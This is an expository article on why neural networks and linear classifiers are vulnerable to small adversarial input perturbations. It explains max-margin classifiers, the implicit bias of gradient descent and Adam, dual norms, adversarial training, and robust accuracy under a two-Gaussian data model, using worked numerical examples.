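# Are max-margin classifiers robust to adversarial perturbations? Implicit bias as an explanation of adversarial vulnerability

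## Margins, adversarial perturbations and implicit bias

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Its margin is the distance from the boundary where its answer changes to the nearest training example, and a max-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier wrong. A large margin should protect against such perturbations, because a small change cannot move an example across a distant boundary. Yet neural networks are vulnerable to very small perturbations, even though theorists have proved that gradient descent, the usual way of training them, tends towards solutions with a large margin of a certain kind. This may be the wrong kind of margin for resisting perturbations, training may stop well before reaching it, or the vulnerability may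 have little to do with margins.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that made the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class. The search only approximates the true minimum, but it succeeded on every sample they tried. Photographs with barely visible changes were classified as "ostrich". On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers fell to 0% accuracy on its training images under an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%, so the direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size. Networks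 with other architectures, or trained on a separate half of the data, also misclassified a fair share of the altered images, so the effect is not specific to one training run.

Adversarial vulnerability does not require a deep network. In the same experiments, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 0% at an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the network's 0.058. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) hypothesized that neural networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. The paper's attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then shifts every coordinate by the same small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Each shift moves a linear function's output slightly in the same direction, and these changes add up over thousands of coordinates. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images,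 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Defences have improved a good deal since then, mostly through adversarial training, or training on attacked examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of the untouched photographs correctly and 75.28% of the attacked ones. The averages across all the models are 87.49% and 53.44%. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, a newer kind of model that links images with text, as highly vulnerable to small perturbations too.

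### Attack budgets and two kinds of accuracy

A proof about robustness has to specify what the adversary may do. Usually the adversary may add any perturbation r with ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the attack budget and p sets the norm used to measure size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ adversary may alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε.

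For a linear classifier the worst attack has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The product y w·x is then positive when the answer is right. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use Hölder's inequality to show that the adversary can lower this product by exactly

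ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The dual norm ‖w‖_q is the ℓ2 norm of the weights for ℓ2 attacks and their ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, for ℓ∞ attacks. The classifier withstands every attack on x within the budget ε if y w·x exceeds ε‖w‖_q.

Standard accuracy is the share of fresh test points, drawn from the same source as the training data, that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Much of the theory of networks deals with a narrower quantity, the input-space margin, which is the distance from a data point to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, defined robustness as this distance and measured it separately on training and test images, counting it as zero for any test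 image the network already misclassified.

A guarantee on training points may not hold for new points, because a classifier can keep its boundary far from every training example and still place it badly for them. This is easier with few examples in many dimensions, so Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi track the sampling ratio δ = n/d, the number of training points n divided by the input dimension d. They also distinguish separable training sets, which some linear classifier labels entirely correctly, from robustly separable ones, which some linear classifier still labels entirely correctly under attack, so that yᵢ w·xᵢ > ε‖w‖_q for every training point i.

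### The hard-margin problem

Separable data usually admit infinitely many perfect linear classifiers. The max-margin classifier is the solution of the hard-margin problem, familiar from support vector machines:

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The boundary is the set where w·x = 0, and the Euclidean distance from a point x to that set is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. At the solution, at least one training point has an output of exactly 1, because otherwise one could shrink w further. That nearest point lies at distance 1/‖w‖₂, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

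A dataset in the plane has two points with label +1, (1, 3) and (3, 3), and one point with label −1, (−3, −1). The weights (1, 0) separate the two classes with the vertical axis as the boundary. The weights (¼, ¼) also separate them, with the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 as the boundary.

| Point | Label | Distance to the vertical axis, w = (1, 0) | Distance to the diagonal, w = (¼, ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
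| (1, 3) | +1 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| (3, 3) | +1 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| (−3, −1) | −1 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| Norm of w | | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Both sets of weights meet the constraints, but (¼, ¼) has the smaller norm and is the solution. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 2 can push (1, 3) across the vertical boundary by moving it to (−1, 3). It can't push any of the points across the diagonal boundary, because that takes a move of at least 2.83. The points nearest the diagonal, (1, 3) and (−3, −1), are the support vectors. The point (3, 3) could move a little without changing the solution.

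The robust max-margin classifier solves the same problem with the worst-case perturbation included in the constraint, yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q ≥ 1. For these three points, the problem has a solution for every ℓ2 budget ε below 2.83. Above that, no line through the origin classifies all three correctly under every allowed perturbation.

### Implicit bias in linear classifiers

Gradient descent can produce a classifier with a large margin without an explicit margin term in the loss. The standard training loss sums either the exponential loss exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) or the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) over the examples, and the two behave alike when the outputs are large. On separable data, neither has a minimum at any finite w. Once every example is on the correct side, scaling w up always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound.

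The growth has no effect on the answers, because w·x and 2w·x have the same sign. Accuracy and the distance to the boundary depend only on the direction w/‖w‖. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent settles on. For every separable dataset, every starting point and every sufficiently small step size,

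w(t)/‖w(t)‖₂ → ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂ as t → ∞,

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin problem. The weights themselves behave like ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, so the convergence in direction is only logarithmic in the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in these terms: the norm keeps increasing while the direction slowly rotates towards the max-margin one.

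The three-point example shows the mechanism. Suppose training has reached w = (5, 0), with the vertical axis as boundary. The correct-side outputs are 5 for (1, 3) and 15 for the other two points. Under the exponential loss, each point's contribution to the gradient is scaled by exp(−output), so the contribution of (1, 3) is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large as that of either other point. The next steps therefore add multiples of (1, 3) to w, which tilts the boundary away from that point. As the weights grow, any lasting difference in output becomes an enormous difference in contribution. In the limit, only the support vectors matter, and w points along a non-negative combination of them, each multiplied by its label. In the example, (¼, ¼) is one sixteenth of (1, 3) plus one sixteenth of (3, 1).

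This is the standard example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, without any explicit penalty in the loss. Vardi (2022) surveys the topic in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. The bias depends on the training algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues point out that replacing plain gradient descent with an adaptive method such as Adam changes it. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to steepest descent with respect to other norms.

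### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

A neural network computes its output Φ(θ; x) from the input x and its weights θ. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative values with zero. Many networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed power L. For a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside the neurons), L is the number of layers. Scaling the weights this way leaves the sign of every output unchanged, so the direction θ/‖θ‖ determines the network's classifications, just as the direction of the single vector w does for a linear classifier.

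Lyu and Li compare directions by the normalised margin,

minᵢ yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖₂ᴸ,

the smallest correct-class output over the training set relative to the size of the weights. This is the parameter-space margin. Maximising it is equivalent to a problem that looks just like the linear one:

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assumed that the loss at some time becomes low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly. They proved that from then on, a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never decreases, and that if the direction of the weights converges, its limit is the direction of a KKT point of the problem above.

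That left open whether the weights converge in direction. Lyu and Li had constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks made of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Together, the two results imply that gradient flow on these networks converges in direction to a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem once it reaches a low enough loss. Networks with skip connections, or with bias terms beyond the first layer, are in general not homogeneous, so the theorem does not cover them. For homogeneous networks, *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT result to steepest descent in any norm.

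KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who formulated the conditions. A set of weights θ is a KKT point if it satisfies the constraints and there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and λᵢ is zero unless the output for point i is exactly 1 on the correct side. (ReLU functions have a kink at zero, where a generalised gradient takes the place of the ordinary one.) For a linear classifier the gradient of w·xᵢ is xᵢ itself, and the formula reduces to the combination of support vectors above. The linear problem is convex, so any point that satisfies these conditions is the optimum. The constraints of a network are not convex. Vardi compares a KKT point to a point where a function's gradient is zero, which need not be a minimum.

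*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1, and a network with two hidden neurons. Initially, one neuron is active on both points and has a positive outgoing weight, while the other is active on neither. The inactive neuron receives no gradient, so it never changes. The active neuron must fit both points by itself, and because they lie in nearly opposite directions from the origin, it can only use their small shared component. Gradient flow converges in direction to incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2 for the active neuron, and zeros for the inactive one. With these weights, both outputs are exactly 1, the KKT conditions hold with both multipliers equal to 2, and ‖θ‖² is 8. Assigning one neuron to each point gives the same outputs with ‖θ‖² of about 3.9, which roughly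 doubles the parameter-space margin.

The KKT point in this example is not even a local optimum, because even slight use of the idle neuron reduces the norm. Vardi and colleagues note that the starting position occurs with constant probability under standard random initialisation. The shortfall becomes arbitrarily large as the two points approach exactly opposite directions. In fully connected networks without ReLUs, which compute linear functions, gradient flow does reach the global optimum. For ReLU networks, though, "gradient descent maximises the margin" is shorthand for a weaker statement about KKT points.

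### Input-space and parameter-space margins

For a linear classifier without an offset, the weights θ are the vector w and L is 1. The parameter-space margin is then minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖₂, which is also the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. An algorithm that maximises the parameter-space margin therefore also maximises this distance.

The parameter-space and input-space margins can differ even without a hidden layer. Soudry and colleagues mention the case of a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b, where the offset b is trained along with the other weights. Gradient descent then tends towards the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas the distance to the boundary depends on ‖w‖ alone. For example, suppose there are two training points on a line, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 9 with label +1. The boundary with the largest input-space margin is the midpoint, x = 4,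 at distance 5 from both points. It has w = 0.2 and b = −0.8, so w² + b² = 0.68. Gradient descent tends instead towards w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, where w² + b² is only 0.50. This solution has a larger parameter-space margin, but its boundary is at x = 1, a distance of 2 from the left-hand point, so its input-space margin is less than half that of the midpoint.

Architecture can have a similar effect. Vardi's survey covers diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden neuron connects to a single neuron in the layer before. These networks compute only linear functions, but minimizing the size of the weights in a two-layer network of this kind minimizes the ℓ1 norm of the resulting vector w, not its ℓ2 norm.

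What links the two margins in general is an inequality that Lyu and Li use. Scale the weights to norm 1, and suppose that the output then changes by at most β for each unit of distance the input moves. The distance from a training point to the boundary is at least

(normalised margin) / β.

In the example on the line, this holds with equality. The solution that gradient descent approaches has a normalised margin of 1.41 and a slope of 0.71, while the midpoint solution has a normalised margin of 1.21 and a slope of 0.24. The implicit bias increases the numerator, which is the normalised margin, but the theorem does not guarantee that β is small. In a ReLU network, the slope also varies across regions of the input space.

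Lyu and Li's own measurements are consistent with this. They trained a convolutional network without bias terms on MNIST for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), continuing long after it reached perfect training accuracy. Between epochs 38 and 10,000 the normalised margin grew about 21-fold. The final network was clearly more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the early one on training images, and also on test images for perturbation budgets above about 0.2. But from epoch 935 to the end, the margin more than doubled while the gain in robust accuracy was very small or absent at some budgets. Lyu and Li suggest that β was changing as well.

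In that experiment, a larger parameter-space margin came with more robustness overall, but this need not happen. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that for two-layer ReLU networks on certain datasets, every KKT point of the margin problem is non-robust, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

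## The case that the largest margin gives the most robust linear classifier

For linear classifiers, a large margin protects against adversarial perturbations, and an exact formula gives the amount of protection. When the data are separable, gradient descent on a linear classifier with no offset tends towards the classifier that withstands the largest ℓ2 attack on its training points. The proof is short and makes no assumption about the distribution the data come from. The result covers only the training points and the ℓ2 norm, so it does not guarantee accuracy on fresh data or robustness to attacks measured in other norms.

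### Distance in the norm of the attack

Because an adversary with budget ε can lower the output y w·x by exactly ε‖w‖_q, the distance from a correctly classified point x to the boundary, measured in the attack norm, is

y w·x / ‖w‖_q.

An ℓ1 adversary is limited in the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the input. It moves the classifier's score furthest by changing only the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the dual norm is that absolute value, ‖w‖_∞.

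The most robust classifier for a training set is the one that keeps the nearest training point as far away as possible. Once w is scaled so that the smallest output is 1, the nearest point lies at distance 1/‖w‖_q, so this classifier solves

minimise ‖w‖_q subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

For ℓ2 attacks, this is the ordinary hard-margin problem. Its solution ŵ withstands every ℓ2 attack smaller than 1/‖ŵ‖₂ on every training point, and any other direction of w fails against some smaller attack. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) state the equivalence for any norm in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, and trace it to a robust optimisation textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski.

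Together with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, this makes a strong case for the optimistic view. Plain gradient descent approaches the most ℓ2-robust linear classifier without generating any attacks or knowing the perturbation budget. Adversarial training needs that budget in advance, and its users usually have to guess it.

The largest-margin classifier is the most robust only among linear classifiers, and its margin can still be small. If two training points with different labels are a distance D apart, every classifier that labels both correctly, linear or not, has a boundary within D/2 of at least one of them.

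### Regularisation as protection against an adversary

A related result is older than the term "adversarial example". Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied data that no linear classifier separates. A support vector machine then has to trade errors against the size of the weights. In the version they analysed, it minimises

c‖w‖_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

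The sum is the hinge loss, which is zero for a point whose output is at least 1 on the correct side and rises linearly below that. The first term is the regulariser, an explicit penalty on large weights. Xu and colleagues proved that dropping the penalty and minimising the hinge loss against an adversary gives the same classifier, if the adversary may move each training point by some rᵢ as long as Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖ₚ ≤ c.

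The proof shows that the most the adversary can add to the total hinge loss is equal to the regulariser, c‖w‖_q. Moving a point by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖_q, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖_q. The adversary can always achieve this maximum. Since the data are not separable, every classifier gets at least one point wrong, and the hinge loss of that point is already on its sloping part, so using the whole budget to move that point adds exactly c‖w‖_q.

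This adversary is weaker than the usual one, whose budget applies to each point separately. Here all the points share a budget of c, so with 1,000 training points the adversary can move one point by c or all of them by c/1,000. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget deliberately, arguing that guarding against worst-case changes to every point at once makes the classifier too conservative, because the corresponding penalty can be as large as nc‖w‖_q.

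The equality also fails on separable data. If every point has an output well above 1, a small perturbation adds nothing to the hinge loss, and the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the loss under attack. This matters for kernel machines. They apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, and some common transformations make any dataset separable. Xu and colleagues show that for continuous kernels on bounded data, protection in the transformed space gives some protection in the input space. For data that are separable in the original space, the distance formula is the stronger argument because it gives each point its own guarantee.

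### The limit of adversarial training

If ordinary training already finds the most ℓ2-robust classifier, it is not obvious what adversarial training could add. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out where it leads. At each step, the algorithm computes the worst perturbation of every training point for the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed points. For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, this amounts to gradient descent on

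(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q)).

If the data are robustly separable at this budget, the weights grow without bound, as in ordinary training, and in the limit only the points with the smallest output under attack still count. Each of them pulls the weights towards yᵢxᵢ − ε∇‖w‖_q, and w lies along a non-negative combination of these pulls. These are the KKT conditions of the robust max-margin problem:

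minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q ≥ 1 for every i.

The problem is convex, so the limit is its optimum. The outer ℓ2 norm comes from gradient descent, and the inner dual norm comes from the attack. Li and colleagues also interpret the limit geometrically, as the ordinary ℓ2 max-margin classifier when each training point is replaced with a ball of radius ε in the attack norm.

For ℓ2 attacks, both norms are the same, and the budget has no effect on the direction of the solution:

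1. Write w = s u with ‖u‖₂ = 1 and s > 0, and let m(u) = minᵢ yᵢ u·xᵢ.
2. The constraints become s(m(u) − ε) ≥ 1, so the smallest possible s for a given u is 1/(m(u) − ε).
3. This is smallest where m(u) is largest, and that u is the ordinary max-margin direction for every budget at which the problem has a solution.

In the three-point example with the diagonal boundary, a budget of 2 raises the norm of the solution from 0.35 to 1.21 but does not move the boundary. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found a corresponding effect in their model of the data, where ℓ2 adversarial training does not change standard accuracy as long as the training set is robustly separable. Li and colleagues prove that this training can still speed up convergence to the limit.

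For other attacks, the direction does depend on the budget. Li and colleagues show that the problem is then equivalent to minimising ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖_q under the ordinary constraints, where η is positive and depends on ε. At ε = 0 the solution is the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. As ε approaches the largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand on the training set, the solution approaches the minimiser of ‖w‖_q alone, which is the most robust classifier against that attack. For budgets in between, the solution is a compromise between these two classifiers, but it always withstands the budget used in training.

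### A guarantee for one norm

The plain max-margin classifier's guarantee covers ℓ2 attacks, but benchmarks for image classifiers often use ℓ∞ attacks. The difference can be large in high dimensions. Take two training points in 101 dimensions, x = (5, 1, …, 1) with label +1 and −x with label −1. Both points impose the same constraint, w·x ≥ 1. The table gives the distance from either point to the boundary for three classifiers.

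| Weights | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = x = (5, 1, …, 1) | 1.19 | 11.2 | 25 |
| w = (1, 0, …, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| w = (1, 1, …, 1) | 1.04 | 10.4 | 105 |

The ℓ2 max-margin classifier has w in the direction of x. Its output at x is 125, and its weights have an ℓ2 norm of 11.2 and an ℓ1 norm of 105, so the ℓ∞ distance from x to the decision boundary is only 125/105, or 1.19. The first coordinate contributes 25 to the output and the hundred small ones together contribute 100. An ℓ∞ adversary who lowers every coordinate by 1.19 brings each small one to about −0.19, and their combined contribution then cancels the first coordinate's remaining contribution. The classifier (1, 0, …, 0) gives the small coordinates zero weight, so the adversary has to lower the first one by 5 to reach the boundary.

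Each classifier is the best in one column, even compared with nonlinear classifiers. The two points are 10 apart in ℓ∞ distance, 22.4 in ℓ2 distance and 210 in ℓ1 distance, and the best entry in each column is half of that, which is the most any classifier can achieve. In this example, the loss of robustness therefore comes entirely from optimising for the wrong norm, not from using a linear classifier.

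A large ℓ2 margin gives some protection against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 norm of a vector in d dimensions is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ∞ distance is at least the ℓ2 distance divided by √d. In the example, this lower bound is 1.11, close to the actual distance of 1.19. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the guaranteed ℓ∞ distance is 1/28 of the ℓ2 distance.

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks fixes the weakness in this example, as the solution to the robust max-margin problem shows. That solution is the vector x with ε subtracted from every coordinate and negative results set to zero. At ε = 0.5, the direction is (4.5, 0.5, …, 0.5) and the ℓ∞ distance is 1.33. At ε = 0.9, the distance is 2.16. From ε = 1 on, the small weights are zero and the distance is 5. The plain max-margin classifier already withstands an attack of size 1 on these two points, so a test at that size alone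 would give no reason to prefer the adversarially trained classifier.

### Selecting the norm through the training method

Faghri and colleagues use the objection to guide the choice of training method. If the most robust classifier for an attack has the smallest dual norm, one can choose a method whose implicit bias minimises that norm. They show how to do this through the optimiser, the architecture or an explicit regulariser.

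For optimisers, they use the theorem on steepest descent from *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest relative to the step's size, and the result depends on the norm used to measure size. On separable data with the exponential loss, it maximises the smallest output relative to that same norm of w. Faghri and colleagues combine this with the dual-norm argument:

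| Step size measured in | Resulting method | Norm of w kept small | Attack resisted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |

In the 101-dimensional example, these methods produce the three classifiers compared above. When the weights start at zero, the negative gradient is always a multiple of x, so gradient descent moves along x. Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, whose gradient is five times as large as the others, and sign gradient descent raises all 101 weights equally. All three methods reach zero training error immediately, but the robustness of their classifiers to ℓ∞ attacks differs almost fivefold.

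The architecture can also determine the norm. Faghri and colleagues consider two-layer linear convolutional networks, which compute a linear function by sliding a filter over the input and then taking a weighted sum. By an earlier theorem, gradient descent on these networks minimises the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w, which measure the strength of each frequency. By duality, the networks are maximally robust to perturbations whose size is limited separately at each frequency. They also have some protection against changes to a few pixels, because such changes spread thinly over all frequencies. For deeper networks, the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point, so the claim of maximal robustness does not extend to them.

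The third route adds an explicit penalty λ‖w‖ to the loss. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the max-margin classifier for the penalty's norm. Unlike adversarial training, this does not require knowing the largest budget the data allow.

Faghri and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data. They drew inputs from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and labelled them with a random linear classifier. The ratio of dimensions to training points ranged from 1 to 32, so the smallest training sets had about three points. They trained each model for up to 10,000 steps with three random seeds, tuned the step sizes and penalties, and measured the largest attack that caused no errors on the training points. For each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the models trained with the predicted optimiser or the predicted regulariser withstood the largest attacks, at or near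 the optimum computed by a convex solver. The methods differed more as the ratio of dimensions to points grew, as expected when more directions fit the data. Coordinate descent and the convolutional network converged slowly and stopped slightly short of the optimum. Adversarial training matched the optimum when the experimenters supplied the maximal attack budget; otherwise, they had to train several models to find that budget.

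These experiments confirm the theorems in the setting the theorems cover, and they measure robustness on the training points. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, had tested the same idea on held-out examples from real data. They trained support vector machines with several regularisers to detect spam from the presence or absence of 200 words and malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. They averaged results over five runs, each using 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half for training and half for testing. The simulated attacker knew the classifier completely and tried to disguise each malicious test sample by changing as few words or keywords as possible, a sparse, ℓ1-type attack.

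The machine with the ℓ∞ penalty on its weights lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew, and it did better than the standard ℓ2 machine. The dual-norm argument predicts this because an ℓ∞ penalty evens out the weights, so no single word has much influence on the classification. Demontis and colleagues tuned all the machines on a score that partly rewarded even weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, but the ranking fits the theory on two quite different tasks.

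Faghri and colleagues question the hypothesis that networks are fragile because they are too linear. They argue that with a suitable optimiser, architecture or penalty, linear models can be robust to a degree that depends on the dataset. The 101-dimensional example supports this, because the same family of linear models contains both the fragile classifier and the best possible one.

The argument is much weaker for deep networks, as Faghri and colleagues acknowledge. If a network's output is φ(x) and the network is linear around each training point, the distance to the boundary is yφ(x)/‖∇φ(x)‖_q, where the gradient is taken with respect to the input. But a network can be nearly flat at the training points and bend sharply just beyond them, in which case the formula greatly overstates the distance. In linear models the smallest penalties had given the most robust classifier, but when they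 trained a network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a defence that penalises changes in the output under attack, robustness got worse as the penalty shrank. Faghri and colleagues suspect that larger networks and longer training would restore the linear pattern, but they did not show this. They also attacked about 25 published CIFAR-10 models, nearly all of them trained for some kind of robustness, with perturbations limited at each frequency. At a budget of 20/255, which they describe as still perceptually small, almost no accuracy remained.

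### The norm that Adam selects

In practice, people choose an optimiser for speed and accuracy, without considering which norm it uses to measure the margin. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, plus a small stability constant to prevent division by zero. Its steps therefore resemble those of sign gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam with a negligible stability constant converges to the maximum ℓ∞-margin solution. The ℓ∞ norm here applies to the weights rather than the perturbation, so by duality this solution is the most robust to ℓ1 attacks. In the 101-dimensional example, it is the classifier with equal weights, which has the smallest ℓ∞ distance of the three.

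A positive stability constant κ eventually changes the outcome, because the gradients shrink during training until κ dominates and Adam behaves like plain gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. PyTorch sets κ to 10⁻⁸ by default. If the step size at iteration t shrinks like 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a number of iterations proportional to (log 1/κ)², but the classifier still nearly maximises the ℓ∞ margin then. The weights have already grown large, and turning them towards the ℓ2 solution takes a number of iterations that grows like a power of 1/κ. If the step size shrinks like 1/t, the number of iterations needed for the turn is exponential in a power of 1/κ. For small κ, a linear classifier trained with Adam can therefore spend a very long time near the solution suited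 to ℓ1 attacks, even though it eventually converges to the one suited to ℓ2 attacks.

Both results assume that every step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier instead. Which attack a linear classifier resists therefore depends on the stability constant, the batch size, the length of training and the data, as well as the optimiser.

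The dependence on the optimiser extends to some networks. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam without the stability constant is also biased towards a large ℓ∞ margin in these networks. They prove that Muon, which orthogonalises its updates to each weight matrix, is biased towards a large margin based on the matrices' spectral norms. Both margins are defined in parameter space, and no duality links the norm of a network's parameters to a norm on its inputs, whereas in a linear classifier the norm of the weights determines which attack the classifier resists.

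In practice, the choice of optimiser affects the robustness of deep networks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares four optimisers on several datasets and architectures and reports large, consistent differences under the same training recipe. Muon gained considerably more robustness than AdamW, a variant of Adam, and was competitive with stochastic gradient descent. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) also found that the optimiser and the architecture can significantly affect robustness, even when training includes attacks. These results support Faghri and colleagues' qualitative claim that the training method matters, but they do not support any exact rule for matching optimisers to attacks in deep networks.

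## How robust max-margin classifiers are on unseen data

How well a max-margin classifier withstands attacks on new points depends on the data distribution, so an exact answer requires a model of the data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi worked out the answer for two Gaussian classes. In their model, the max-margin classifier resists these attacks only if it has enough training data relative to the number of input dimensions. With too little data it can be very fragile, even though its margin on the training points is then largest.

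### Two Gaussian classes

Each label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = yμ + z,

where μ is a fixed vector and the coordinates of z are independent standard normal noise. The inputs form two round clouds, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. The length V = ‖μ‖₂ is the distance from each centre to the origin, in units of the noise. The clouds overlap, so no classifier labels every new point correctly.

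Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi let the number of training examples n and the number of weights d grow together, with the sampling ratio δ = n/d fixed. Some error in the learned direction of μ then remains however large the dataset is, and its size depends on δ. If d stayed fixed as n grew, a good training method would eventually learn the direction exactly.

The attack budget is ε = ε₀‖μ‖ₚ, a multiple of the length of μ in the attack norm. An adversary who could move inputs by 2μ could turn either class into the other, so the budgets of interest are comparable to the length of μ. These budgets are still tiny compared with the inputs. With V = 2, ε₀ = 0.3 and 10,000 dimensions, the ℓ2 budget is 0.6, while a typical input has a length of about 100 because of the noise. As with adversarial images, a change of less than 1% can therefore alter the classifier's answer.

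### From alignment to accuracy

For a classifier with weights w, the correct-side output on a new point is

y w·x = w·μ + y w·z.

The first term is the same for every point. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The output is positive, and the answer right, with probability

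standard accuracy = Φ(w·μ / ‖w‖₂).

The worst attack lowers the output of every point by the same amount, ε‖w‖_q, so

robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖_q) / ‖w‖₂).

For ℓ2 attacks these formulas become very simple. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between w and μ, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Then w·μ equals ρV‖w‖₂, the damage ε‖w‖₂ equals ε₀V‖w‖₂, and the length of w cancels:

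standard accuracy = Φ(ρV), robust accuracy = Φ(V(ρ − ε₀)).

Suppose V = 2 and ε₀ = 0.3. A classifier with ρ = 0.6 has a standard accuracy of 88.5% and a robust accuracy of 72.6%. With perfect alignment (ρ = 1), the figures are 97.7% and 91.9%. Both accuracies rise with ρ, so in this model the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust against ℓ2 attacks.

When ε₀ exceeds ρ, robust accuracy is below one half, which is worse than guessing. A classifier with ρ = 0.2 labels 65.5% of unperturbed points correctly, but only 42.1% under attack. Since ρ depends on how well the classifier has learned the direction of μ, too little data makes it more vulnerable to attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reached a similar conclusion from a Gaussian model, and *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) found the best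 accuracy that any method can guarantee from a given amount of data in such a model.

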